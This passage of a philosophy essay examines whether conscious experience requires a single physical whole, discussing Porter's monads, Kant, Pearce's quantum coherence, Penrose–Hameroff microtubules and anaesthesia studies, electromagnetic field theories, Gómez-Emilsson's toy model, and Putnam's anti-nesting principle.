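The claim about causation is close to Hume's view that a cause and its effect are distinct existences, but it needs qualifying. The distinct things may be events in the life of a single thing, since a person's worry in the morning can cause her headache in the afternoon. Porter needs to allow this too, because his monads change over time. Also, a child arguably could not have existed without her particular parents. But she is still not an aspect of them, and it is enough for the argument that causes and effects are not aspects of each other.

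The claim about experience is much harder to establish. It is convincing for a single patch of colour, but less so for the woman who sees her friend's face and hears her friend's voice, because she could have had either experience without the other. Porter could answer that if the woman's ears had been covered, she would have had a very similar visual experience, but not the same one. Someone who thinks experiences are built from separable pieces would say it was the same one, and nothing in the woman's experience seems to settle which view is right.

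Music seems to offer better examples. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Unity of Consciousness*, Vallicella describes hearing the chord C–E–G and then C–E flat–G. To hear the first chord as major, one has to hear how the notes are related, not just hear C, hear E and hear G at the same time. This awareness of how they are related includes the hearing of each note. Vallicella concludes that one's whole consciousness at that moment is more than the sum of its parts.

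This shows that the E sounds the way it does partly because of its neighbours. But people can also hear an E alone, though not as the middle note of a major chord. The note is to the chord as the square is to the cube, so the example supports only the weaker kind of dependence, which functionalists already accept.

Another possibility is that unity is an illusion. A commenter on Porter's post noted that when someone touches a hot plate, the order in which she seems to experience the events is not reliable. If the brain can mislead us about that order, the commenter argued, it can also mislead us about unity, so Porter isn't entitled to use unity as a premise.

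Porter's general answer to arguments of this kind is that an appearance exists even when nothing outside the mind corresponds to it. A hallucinated red patch is still an experience of red. This is a good answer if "unity" means phenomenal unity. If it seems to someone that she is seeing a face and hearing a voice together, there is something it is like for her to have both, and that is all phenomenal unity requires. But Porter needs ontological unity, which concerns what kind of thing has the experience, and an experience can be exactly as it seems without revealing what kind of thing has it.

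### From the experience to the thing that has it

Porter also needs an assumption about identity to conclude that no system is conscious. If an experience is a physical state, he thinks, the two must have the same elements, related in the same ways. He lists some of the relations he finds in experience: things appear simultaneous, sensations join into a shape, a thought combines several ideas, and all of this is present to one observer. He finds it extremely problematic to identify these with spatial relations. He thinks causal relations are somewhat more promising for a materialist, but not much more.

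One commenter replied with the example of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. A program on this computer has parts, but each part is spread over the whole memory, so the program's parts don't match any spatial division of the hardware. Yet the hardware is an ordinary collection of components. Another commenter pointed out that this does not quite refute Porter, who had denied only that consciousness could be *directly* identical with something built from spatial parts. The program is related to the hardware indirectly, and Porter would count an indirect relation between mind and brain as dualism.

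That is a very broad use of "dualism". It covers the many functionalists who believe that a brain's organisation gives rise to an experience without each element of the experience being a piece of the brain. They can agree with Porter that the elements of an experience are not separate things and still hold that a system of separate things has the experience.

A third commenter said that Porter's reasoning would also apply to symphonic music, because the parts of a symphony are not spatial either. Porter answered that "symphonic music" could mean the performances, what the listeners experience or the abstract work, and that these have different kinds of parts. This seems right, but a performance has melodies and movements among its parts, and nobody thinks it needs more than players, instruments and air. Porter still has to explain why an experience is different, and he can do so only by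 returning to the claim that its elements depend on the whole.

### Leibniz's mill and Kant's reply

Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714) asks readers to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until we could walk into it as we would walk into a mill. Inside, he argued, we would find parts that push one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception belongs to simple substances and not to machines.

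The usual objection is that a visitor who looks at the parts one by one may miss what they do together. Porter's argument is less vulnerable to this because it gives a reason why no arrangement of the parts could be enough, regardless of what a visitor would notice. His monads interact, whereas Leibniz's cannot act on one another and have perceptions that agree only because God has arranged it.

Other philosophers used the unity of thought to argue that the soul is simple, meaning that it has no parts. Kant called this argument the "Achilles" of its kind and criticised it in the Second Paralogism of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). The argument anticipates James's twelve people by more than a century. If several beings each have one word of a verse, the argument goes, they do not think the verse, so whatever thinks it cannot be made of several beings.

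Kant replied that a thought with many parts might be the joint product of many things, as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. We can't rule this out by analysing what a thought is or by appealing to experience. When I think of myself as "I", I don't represent any parts, but representing myself this way isn't evidence that I have none.

Porter doesn't need a simple soul, because his monads can be extremely complex. But he does infer the unity of the thinker from the unity of a thought, which is the step Kant questioned. His best reply would be that Kant's comparison with a moving body fails. Each part of the body would have its own motion even if the rest of the body did not exist, but Porter thinks the elements of an experience depend on the whole. This reply is only as strong as his evidence for that dependence.

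Vallicella offers a recent version of the older argument. Someone sits by a fire, sees the flames, smells the smoke and hears the logs crackle, and experiences all of this as one fire. Any piece of the brain, however small, has parts that lie outside one another. But consciousness of the fire is a "simple unity", so no piece of the brain can unify it. Vallicella concludes that no material system is conscious. He directs this conclusion at claims about conscious computers, but it applies equally to brains.

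The argument is weakest in its use of the word "simple". Vallicella grants that hearing a chord includes hearing its notes, so an experience is not simple in the sense of having no parts. If it is simple only in the sense of being unified, something with parts might still be able to have that experience. Porter's version avoids this difficulty by allowing a unity to have many aspects.

Dualists begin from the same premise. William Hasker argues that a person's awareness of a complex scene can't consist of different parts of her brain each being aware of part of the scene. He infers that there is an immaterial subject, which the brain produces somewhat as a magnet produces a field. Vallicella neither accepts nor rejects the inference to a soul. So even if the premise about unity is true, it doesn't support Porter's physical monad over an immaterial subject.

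### How many unities are in a head?

Porter's criterion deals well with the system/subsystem problem, in which a brain minus one neuron seems to count as an additional mind. If a person is a single entangled whole, a portion of that whole has no complete state of its own, so it is not an additional thing and can't be an additional mind. The same reasoning rules out nesting, because two monads that became entangled would be replaced by one monad and would not survive as minds inside it. This gives opponents of nested minds a more principled argument than a rule adopted just to exclude nesting.

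However, the criterion doesn't imply that each brain contains only one mind. If monads are everywhere, a brain contains an enormous number of them. Porter predicts that the part of the brain responsible for consciousness is one large entangled subsystem, but he gives no argument that there will be only one. Two such subsystems, if complex enough, would presumably be two people in one head, and neither would have to be aware of the other. Porter could reasonably leave this question to biologists, but then his theory would not explain why each body seems to have only one person.

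A commenter asked how Porter's hypothesis could make sense of split-brain patients, since cutting the nerve fibres between the hemispheres surely can't divide a monad. This would be a serious objection to Leibniz, whose monads are indivisible. But in Porter's hypothesis, a complex monad can turn into simpler ones, and entanglements that form and dissolve fix the boundaries between monads. So he could have said that the operation sometimes divides one self into two.

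He replied that most of the brain's computation is ordinary and unconscious even if his hypothesis is true, so cutting the fibres would disrupt that computation and affect what the patient can do. He said he had nothing to say from a quantum perspective about what such patients experience. He thought it was a bigger problem to explain how entanglement could extend beyond a single neuron at all. Until somebody solves that problem, the theory is compatible both with the cut making two subjects and with it leaving one subject with less information.

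The view also explains little about how a self lasts. In Porter's physics, the universe repeatedly jumps from one set of monads to another, and he doesn't say what makes a monad after a jump the same self as one before it. Vallicella thinks that hearing a melody requires a self that stays the same from the first note to the last, not just a series of hearings.

Kant, in a note to his Third Paralogism, suggests a way around this. A moving ball can pass its whole motion to the next ball in a row. In the same way, he writes, each thing in a series might pass on its states, together with the consciousness of them, so that the last would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own. If so, hearing the end of a melody as the end requires a present state that retains the earlier notes, but not a single thing that heard them all. Porter could accept this, but he would then be saying that a mind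 is one thing at each moment and perhaps many over a lifetime.

### Too much unity

The more basic difficulty is that entanglement spreads. Quantum systems usually become entangled when they interact, so by the standard equations a brain soon shares an entangled state with the air around it, and the air becomes entangled with everything it touches. If a single thing is whatever has a quantum state of its own, the universe might be the only single thing. The boundary problem therefore returns, and entanglement doesn't obviously handle it better than causal links do.

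Porter's 2009 solution was to choose a version of quantum mechanics in which most things are disentangled at any given time and entanglements are fairly local and brief. He also needs a choice of this kind because the three-qubit state above does not determine which two qubits form the pair. One can group the terms to pair the first qubit with the third, or the second with the third, leaving the remaining qubit alone. The laws that govern the jumps would have to select one grouping, and Porter has not supplied those laws. He calls the proposal more of a research program than a theory.

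In a later comment he admits that entanglement could give too much unity. The parts of a self have to be objectively tied together and objectively separate from other selves. He thinks a quantum theory could in principle provide both, but only with somewhat unusual laws or an unusual account of what exists. He has also become less committed to entanglement, and now says it is still wide open what kind of structure could connect physics with conscious states. His main argument against computational theories is now about vagueness.

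### If thought does not depend on quantum effects

Porter's view implies that quantum effects make a difference to conscious thought, and he concedes that good evidence for this is still lacking. If none appears, and experience turns out to depend on large-scale states of neurons, such as the concentrations of ions on either side of their membranes, he says he would probably fall back on property dualism, the view that physical things also have mental properties that are not themselves physical. Special laws would then link many different brain states to the same experience, because moving a few ions would usually make no difference to what the person felt.

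This would change Porter's position considerably. The ions and membranes are a system in his sense, many distinct things that affect one another. If a law attaches an experience to their joint state, a plurality can be the physical basis of a single experience. That experience might still be unified, but the laws would determine how many experiences there were. Property dualism allows a law that gives one experience to a brain, another to each hemisphere and another to the nation, so Porter would need a new reason to reject minds made of minds.

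Porter has himself identified another problem with his fallback view. The temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of its particles, and he argues that saying the temperature caused something is shorthand for what the particles did. He thinks that if mental states correspond to similar summaries of a brain's condition, they too cause nothing, even if the correspondence is a dualist one. Unless he can show where that argument goes wrong, his fallback view implies that a person's pain does not make her cry out.

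## Physical candidates for such a single thing

Porter is one of several people who have searched physics for something that could be a whole mind. A candidate must do more than accompany consciousness. It needs a boundary that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the brain, or the boundary problem returns. It has to be complex enough to match everything in a moment of experience. It also needs effects of its own, because people talk about their experiences, and a whole without effects could not cause them to do so.

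The philosopher David Pearce has an explicit argument that such a thing must exist. Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, puts it in four steps, and Pearce accepts the summary:

1. A person's experiences at one time are unified.
2. Only the physical is real, so a mind is identical with some physical state.
3. So some physical state must be unified in the way the experience is.
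4. Only quantum-coherent states are unified in that way.

A functionalist can dispute the claim about identity, as she can Porter's similar assumption. Vinding adds that someone could accept every other claim while remaining undecided about the one on quantum coherence, which leaves room for other candidates, such as fields.

Pearce is a physicalist but not a materialist. Like Porter, he thinks physics leaves out what things are like in themselves, and he proposes that everything physical consists of experience. On this view, the ingredients of experience are everywhere, but minds are rare. If a waking brain were only a collection of separate neurons, each with its own speck of experience, Pearce would call it a "micro-experiential zombie", because no single subject would have all the specks together. He thinks the same of the population of the United States, however fast its members exchange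 signals. He therefore needs something that joins the neurons in a waking brain but not the citizens of a country.

### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of states that would exclude one another in everyday life. A qubit in the state $|0\rangle + |1\rangle$ has no hidden value of 0 or 1. Physicists know this because the terms can interfere. When electrons pass through two slits, the contributions from the two routes reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, which produces bands on the screen. The bands appear only if the terms keep a steady phase relation, which physicists call coherence.

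Superposition alone does not turn several things into one. Suppose two qubits are each in a superposition:

$$(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)(|0\rangle + |1\rangle) = |00\rangle + |01\rangle + |10\rangle + |11\rangle$$

This is a superposition of four joint states, but each qubit still has a complete state of its own. In $|00\rangle + |11\rangle$, by contrast, the qubits are entangled, like the pair in Porter's example. Making a single thing from many neurons therefore requires entanglement.

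Decoherence is what happens when a system's surroundings become entangled with it. If $E$ stands for the surroundings, a collision with an air molecule might have this effect:

$$(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)\,|E\rangle \;\rightarrow\; |0\rangle|E_0\rangle + |1\rangle|E_1\rangle$$

Once $E_0$ and $E_1$ differ enough, nobody can detect interference by measuring only the qubit. The superposition still exists, but it now includes the surroundings, and in practice nobody can reverse the process.

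Brains are warm and wet, and their ions constantly collide with water molecules and with one another. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in the brain would lose their coherence within about $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-13}$ seconds, far less time than a nerve impulse, which lasts about a thousandth of a second. Many scientists thought this refuted quantum theories of the mind.

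### Pearce's neuronal superpositions

Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, accepts Tegmark's calculations but rejects his conclusion. He proposes that a mind is a rapid succession of coherent states, each spanning the neurons that detect the colours, edges, shapes and motions in a scene. Neuroscientists see these neurons firing in synchrony, but Pearce suspects their instruments are too slow to show a superposition underneath. On this view, Tegmark's decoherence times give the frame rate of experience, somewhere between $10^{13}$ and $10^{20}$ frames per second. Pearce compares this to a film, in which we don't notice the separate frames.

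According to Qualia Computing's *Schrödinger's Neurons* (2016), Pearce presented the idea and a test for it at a consciousness conference in Tucson. He proposes no new law of physics. In notes published by BLTC Research, he says he is only treating as significant an effect that most physicists would dismiss as too brief to matter. He calls the conjecture absurd but thinks an experiment should settle it.

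The obvious objection is that such brief states would be noise. Even at the slowest of Pearce's frame rates, a single nerve impulse spans ten billion frames. Pearce replies that quantum states undergo a kind of natural selection, because some survive contact with their surroundings better than others. The physicist Wojciech Zurek calls this process quantum Darwinism. Pearce thinks it could favour states that match useful patterns in the world. He admits he has not worked out how this would happen in a brain.

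He also has to explain why the brain would effectively become a pack of separate neurons in dreamless sleep, as he says it does. Heat and collisions between ions cause decoherence, and neither changes much when someone falls asleep. If waking brains have brief superpositions, sleeping brains should too, so the difference would have to lie in which neurons the superpositions include.

Another problem concerns what Pearce's states contain. Suppose one cell detects red, another detects a square, and both are firing. The cells are then in a definite arrangement, not a superposition, and each has its own state. We could make the pair one thing by entangling them in a superposition of "both firing" and "neither firing". But it is unclear why this superposition should feel like seeing a red square, when neither cell detects anything in one of its terms. Pearce thinks the wavefunction encodes the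 exact character of experience, but concedes that nobody knows how to read it.

His proposed test would use living neurons in a dish:

1. Researchers train the network to recognise several inputs.
2. They record which feature-detecting neurons fire together for each input.
3. They look for quantum interference among those neurons on timescales shorter than $10^{-15}$ seconds.

According to Pearce, if there is no interference when standard theory predicts it, quantum mechanics breaks down at this scale and his conjecture is false. If there is interference, but it involves neurons unrelated to what the network is recognising, the superpositions are noise and his conjecture is also false. He predicts that the interference will involve exactly the neurons that fire together for the object recognised.

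Nobody can do this yet. Physicists have observed interference with carbon molecules of 60 and 70 atoms, and later with larger molecules, but a working network of neurons is far bigger and can't be cooled to slow decoherence. A match of the kind Pearce predicts would show that the right neurons share a quantum state, which would be hard to explain on any ordinary view of the brain. To conclude that they share an experience, we would still need Pearce's assumption that experience is what physical states are like in themselves.

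Even then, decoherence would not provide a sharp boundary. Pearce told Vinding that decoherence is never complete, and that the whole multiverse has ontological unity without being a mind. So even on his view, ontological unity is not sufficient for a mind. A mind presumably differs from the multiverse in how strongly its parts remain coherent, which is a matter of degree.

### Penrose and Hameroff's microtubules

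The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff look for quantum states in the microtubules inside neurons. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, made of units of a protein called tubulin. They give cells their shape and help move materials around inside the cell. According to Penrose and Hameroff's theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins enter a joint superposition that then collapses by itself, and each collapse is a moment of experience.

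Penrose thinks a superposition of two arrangements of mass is also a superposition of two slightly different curvatures of spacetime. He expects it to be unstable and to last for about

$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $E_G$ is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two arrangements. More mass in superposition means a larger $E_G$ and an earlier collapse. Pearce thinks there is no collapse, so the first result that would refute him, a failure of interference, is one that Penrose and Hameroff would welcome.

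Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, trace how the theory's numbers have changed. Penrose and Hameroff first set the collapse time $t$ at 25 milliseconds, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles per second. This required about $2 \times 10^{10}$ tubulins out of roughly $10^{19}$ in the brain. But 25 milliseconds is a very long time to avoid decoherence. In 2014 they considered collapses after $10^{-7}$ seconds, which require about $10^{15}$ tubulins. They suggested that fast oscillations with slightly different frequencies could interfere to produce slower beats at the speed of ordinary brain rhythms.

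This makes coherence easier to maintain because the state lasts for less time, but harder because it has to include far more protein. Ma and Wang say that times as short as $10^{-12}$ seconds would also be feasible. But if the number of tubulins keeps rising in proportion, a collapse after $10^{-12}$ seconds would need about $10^{20}$ of them, ten times as many as the brain contains.

Tegmark estimated $10^{-13}$ seconds for microtubules. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that he had assumed the wrong kind of superposition, with the two positions of the mass much too far apart. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, give the corrected time as $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. Ma and Wang give it as $10^{-16}$ seconds, but this is shorter than Tegmark's figure, so it must be a mistake if the reply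 was meant to help the theory. These figures are all calculated from a model and depend heavily on what it assumes about tubulin.

Laboratory measurements are more informative. Ma and Wang report quantum states in microtubules that lasted about $10^{-8}$ seconds, far longer than Tegmark's estimate but only a tenth as long as the 2014 version of the theory needs. The measurements concerned how energy from light moves between molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin. They did not detect the superposition of the mass of many tubulins that Penrose's collapse requires.

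### Evidence from anaesthesia

Anaesthetics provide a way to test the theory because they remove consciousness while leaving much else in the body working. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* describes a proposed mechanism in which anaesthetic molecules settle in oily pockets in tubulin and disturb the quantum states there. If this is right, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness.

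Khan and colleagues tested this on eight male rats. They repeatedly exposed each rat to 4% isoflurane gas and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, which they counted as lost when the rat stayed on its back for 30 seconds after someone turned it over. After several control sessions, they injected the rat with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and repeated the sessions. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

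After the drug, the rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer. The standardised difference was 1.9, which is very large.

The weakness is that the drug sessions always came after the control sessions, so the rats could have been building up a tolerance to the gas. Khan and colleagues argued that tolerance could not account for a delay of 69 seconds, because what they considered a cautious estimate of its effect was 2.5 seconds a day over 16 days, or 40 seconds. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, almost all of it within those 40 seconds. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer to go under, though over about 70 days. However, the 40-second estimate was not statistically different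 from zero, and some comparisons suggested that repeated sessions made rats go under faster. A control group given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much clearer.

Later findings point in the same direction. Ma and Wang report that researchers broadly replicated the effect in mice, using several drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II* says the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. The evidence from people is weaker. Khan and colleagues report that surgical patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy had a stronger blood pressure response to the first cut and needed more opioids than other patients, but their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly.

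If all these findings hold up, they would show that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work, but not that microtubules are conscious. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, including some they need for signalling. Khan and colleagues concede that an anaesthetic could interfere with this transport and reduce brain activity in an entirely classical way. They think the result still favours the quantum theory somewhat, because that theory predicted it and the classical theories did not. That is reasonable, but the result is evidence about where anaesthetics act, and a functionalist could accept it without changing any of her views.

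Experiments on microtubules outside the body deal more directly with quantum states. Aarat Kalra and colleagues measured how far energy from absorbed light travels along a microtubule. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance was 6.6 nanometres, and it fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang say that ordinary hopping of energy from molecule to molecule does not easily explain the distance measured without anaesthetic. But 6.6 nanometres is only about a quarter of the width of one microtubule. The gap between neurons at a chemical synapse is 20 to 40 nanometres, so this energy would not cross a single synapse, let alone join the neurons that respond to a face with those that respond to a voice.

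In 2024, Babcock and colleagues reported a larger collective effect among tens of thousands of tryptophans in microtubule networks at room temperature. In this effect, called superradiance, many molecules emit light together more strongly than they could separately. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics reduce it reversibly and in proportion to the dose. A positive result would strengthen the link between anaesthesia and quantum effects in microtubules, but it would not show whether one such collective state extends across a brain.

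Two other research programmes look for quantum links on a larger scale. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that entangled phosphorus nuclei, carried in clusters of calcium and phosphate, could end up in different neurons and make them release their signalling chemicals together. Researchers tested a related prediction in mice, using two forms of calcium, only one of which has nuclear spin. Removing calcium had deepened anaesthesia, and both forms reversed this effect, with no significant difference between them reported by Ma and Wang. Even if Fisher were right, the result would be synchronised firing, and Pearce thinks synchrony can't unify separate neurons.

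Christian Kerskens and a colleague used magnetic resonance imaging to look for entanglement in living people. They found signals that followed the heartbeat and weakened when people lost consciousness. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) counts these signals as direct evidence of a large entangled state in the brain and argues that such a state solves the binding problem. But a critic replied that pulsing blood and other classical causes could produce similar signals, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

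A brain-wide entangled state would at least be the right kind of thing for someone who wants ontological unity. Ma and Wang discuss a proposal that entanglement in microtubules corresponds to the unity of a person's experience. They think the proposal is an advance but depends on substantial metaphysical assumptions. Nobody has detected such a state in microtubules across a living brain, and there is no agreed reason why it would be conscious.

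### Electromagnetic fields

A field is another candidate for a single whole, and it doesn't require protecting a fragile quantum state. The molecular geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposed in 2002 that consciousness belongs to the brain's electromagnetic field. When a neuron fires, charged ions cross its membrane and disturb the field nearby. If neurons fire at unrelated times, their disturbances mostly cancel. If they fire together, the disturbances add up, which McFadden takes to explain why awareness tends to accompany synchronous firing. He also thinks the field can influence what a person does and says by triggering neurons that are already close to firing.

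The theory is attractive because a field is continuous. Signals that stay separate in different neurons overlap in the field the neurons produce, so the field seems to bring the information together physically.

The consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who also favours a physical whole, argues that this is not enough. In *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, he points out that a classical field at one place can affect another place only through the space between them, so we can always describe the field as many small pieces that act on their neighbours. On this view, a continuous field is a system in Porter's sense, but without gaps.

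Tegmark suggested that we should worry less about pieces. In a passage that BLTC Research reproduces, he compares thoughts to the vibrations of a guitar string. We can describe the string by the position of each point or by the strength of each harmonic. The harmonics extend along the whole string, and switching to the second description requires no new physics. Tegmark concludes that "there is no binding problem."

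Pearce objects that Tegmark takes for granted the unified observer who sees waves as objects. But in an ideal string, each harmonic continues at its own strength whatever the others are doing, and this is a fact about the string, not just a convenience for observers. However, the harmonics all occupy the same string and have no edges within it, so the comparison does not help us decide how many minds a brain contains.

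Edges are also a problem for McFadden. The brain's field extends beyond the skull, where electrodes can detect it, and overlaps with the fields of phones and other people. Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, of the Qualia Research Institute, try to solve this problem with topology, the mathematics of properties that survive stretching and bending. They propose that field lines or other features of the brain's field can close off a region, which they call a topological pocket. Every point inside a pocket connects to every other by a path that crosses no break or pinch point. Each moment of experience would correspond to one pocket.

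This would give consciousness the sort of boundary it needs, because whether a region is closed does not depend on how anyone chooses to describe it. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also think that observers moving at different speeds would agree about whether it is closed, even though they would measure different electric and magnetic fields. Topological changes can also have large effects, as when magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a solar flare and release an enormous amount of energy. Because pockets would not overlap, no mind would contain another.

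However, it is not obvious what would enclose a pocket. An electric field has three components, and all three normally vanish together only at isolated points, which can't surround anything. A surface where one chosen quantity passes through zero could enclose a region, but the theory would have to justify choosing that quantity. A brain might also contain a great many pockets at once, and we would need to know which one was the person.

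Gómez-Emilsson now says that strong critiques of the electromagnetic proposal have appeared, and that field topology might not be the answer. He still defends the general idea that some topological boundary makes a whole, and gives two arguments for it that don't depend on electromagnetism.

### Units fixed in advance

Gómez-Emilsson's main argument is about systems whose basic units never change. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its eight neighbours. Some arrangements of cells, called gliders, seem to move across the grid. But the rule doesn't refer to gliders, and the cells would behave the same way if nobody had thought of gliders. He concludes that a glider is a pattern we pick out rather than a thing with effects of its own.

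He calls the cells "fixed buckets" because each holds a small, fixed amount of information. In his view, giving the cells their own clocks instead of a shared one makes no difference, and neither does connecting the units more closely. Two gears that mesh are still two gears, however precisely one turns the other. He applies the same reasoning to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's model of the universe, in which a network grows and rewires itself by replacing small patterns with others. These replacements change the number of units but not what counts as a unit.

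The argument can be set out as follows:

1. In a system with fixed units and fixed local rules, the units and rules account for everything that happens.
2. So a larger pattern in the system has no effects beyond those of its units.
3. A pattern with no further effects is one thing only from an observer's point of view.
4. A person's experience is one thing whether or not anybody observes it.
5. So no such system has an experience like a person's.

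The weakest part of Gómez-Emilsson's argument is the claim that such a pattern is one thing only for an observer. Gliders moved across simulated grids before anyone named them, and once we have defined the shape, whether a grid contains one is a matter of fact. A pattern can therefore be real without being fundamental. Gómez-Emilsson could answer that minds need a stronger kind of unity than gliders have, but his opponents dispute exactly that. Functionalists think an organised pattern of units can have experiences even though the units cause everything the pattern does.

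He once gave a different argument, based on time. Qualia Computing's *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* says that in a classical system, a change in one part takes time to affect the others, so there is no whole at any one moment, whereas the parts of an experience are present together. But this would also count against electromagnetic fields, because changes in them travel no faster than light. The argument also assumes that if something has an experience of simultaneous things, its own parts must be connected instantaneously.

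As a test, the post proposes replacing the fibres between the hemispheres with synthetic ones that do the same job. If unity then broke down, transmitting information would not be enough to produce unity. But if the new fibres did the same job, the person would still say that her experience was unified, and it is hard to see what else could reveal the breakdown.

### A toy model of a whole

To show what a system without fixed buckets might look like, Gómez-Emilsson describes a simple model. It starts with points, each of which stands for an elementary bit of experience, and arrows that stand for influence. Suppose there are five points and seven arrows:

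A→B, A→C, B→C, C→A, C→D, D→E, E→D

The model first divides the points into strongly connected groups. Two points belong to the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. A, B and C form a group, since A leads to B, B to C and C back to A. D and E form another. The arrow from C to D does not join the groups, because no arrow leads back. Each group counts as a separate mind, or monad.

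Next, each group settles into a joint state. The model uses PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages, which gives a point a high weight if other points with high weights lead to it. With a damping factor of 0.85, a point receives 85% of its weight through arrows, and the remaining 15% of the total is shared equally. Inside the first group, where the arrow from C to D does not count, the weights must satisfy

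$$A = 0.05 + 0.85\,C$$

$$B = 0.05 + 0.85\,\frac{A}{2}$$

$$C = 0.05 + 0.85\left(\frac{A}{2} + B\right)$$

A is halved because it divides its weight between two arrows. The solution is A = 0.388, B = 0.215 and C = 0.397. D and E get 0.5 each. The model then adds and removes arrows according to the weights, finds the new groups and starts again.

If we add a single arrow from E to A, one can get from any point to any other, and the two groups become one. All the weights change, partly because five points now share a total of one:

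| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One group, after adding E→A | 0.218 | 0.123 | 0.227 | 0.218 | 0.215 |

The groups never overlap, so the model has no nested minds. The groups can vary in size, and the arrows determine their boundaries without an observer. But arrows represent influence, so if they alone determine the boundaries, minds in this model seem to be made out of causal interaction, which is what believers in ontological unity set out to avoid.

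It would also form groups very easily. When two people talk, each affects the other, so arrows run both ways and their brains would belong to one group. Arrows also run both ways between a person and her surroundings when she drops a cup and hears it break. To keep people separate, Gómez-Emilsson would have to say which physical influences count as arrows, which he admits he has left vague.

He answers the worry about causal interaction by saying that the arrows only show which things form the whole. The group is a whole because it updates all at once. Many things may happen inside it while it settles, but the rest of the world can interact only with the settled state. In the example, D never interacts with a half-finished C. The intermediate steps cannot affect anything outside the group, so observing them from outside is impossible, not merely hard.

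This goes beyond ordinary causal interaction, but only because the model has an extra law. PageRank alone does not require unity. A computer usually finds the weights by starting with a guess and repeatedly updating each point from the points that lead to it. If A, B and C each start at one third, the first round gives 0.333, 0.192 and 0.475, the second gives 0.454, 0.192 and 0.355, and the numbers gradually settle. Each round is as local as a step in the Game of Life. A soap bubble also settles, into the shape with the least surface, but Gómez-Emilsson denies that it is a true whole because each patch only pulls on its neighbours. By the same reasoning, PageRank does not produce a true whole unless a law of nature hides the rounds from everything outside the group.

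A believer in nested minds could write a different law, in which small groups settle first and then settle again as parts of larger ones. So the model shows that a world could have wholes with real boundaries and effects of their own, but not that our world does. (Whether a computer that ran the model would contain such wholes is a further question.)

Gómez-Emilsson thinks that an effect in quantum physics, the Aharonov–Bohm effect, shows that nature has something of the kind. Physicists send electrons around both sides of a coil that has a magnetic field inside it and none outside. The electrons never enter the field, yet the interference pattern shifts when its strength changes. The two routes differ in phase by

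$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{q\,\Phi}{\hbar}$$

where $q$ is the electron's charge and $\Phi$ is the magnetic flux through the coil. The shift depends on the flux that the whole loop encloses, not on the magnetic field at any point along it. He speculates that the hollow insides of microtubules might confine something in a similar way, though he does not commit himself to this.

The effect is real, and its outcome depends on the loop as a whole. But it does not fuse the things around the loop into one, and some physicists explain it by the magnetic potential, which is present along the electron's route even where the field is zero. A reader of *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind* complained that the step from quantum topology to minds skips many levels of abstraction. Gómez-Emilsson describes his model as a constraint on theories of consciousness rather than a solution, and says it is still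 an open question whether any part of the brain satisfies it.

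## Causal theories that allow only one mind per system

Nobody has yet found the kind of physical whole that Porter, Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson are looking for. But someone who finds nested minds hard to believe can reject them without it. She can accept that the right causal organisation makes a mind and add an anti-nesting principle, a rule that no conscious thing has conscious parts. This principle is easier to state than to justify on grounds other than convenience.

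### Putnam's bees

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, not a chemical state of its brain. He described organisms with machine tables like the one in Block's example, except that his tables gave probabilities for what happens next. On his view, an organism can feel pain if it has a suitable table, which would include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience and sensors that signal damage.

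Putnam then added the condition that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that separately have tables of this kind. The only reason he gave was to rule out counting a swarm of bees as a single subject that feels pain.

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* objects that Putnam never explains what is absurd about a swarm in pain. Even if today's swarms feel nothing, he gives no reason why conscious bees could not evolve into a swarm that feels something. His condition looks like an unjustified exception to a theory in which otherwise only organisation matters.

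The condition's exact scope is also unclear. Block points out that if it excludes only things whose parts are all sentient, it doesn't exclude his nation of China, because the artificial body is a part and is not sentient. If it excludes anything with a sentient part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites feel no pain. Block therefore considers a narrower version, which forbids only sentient parts that play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

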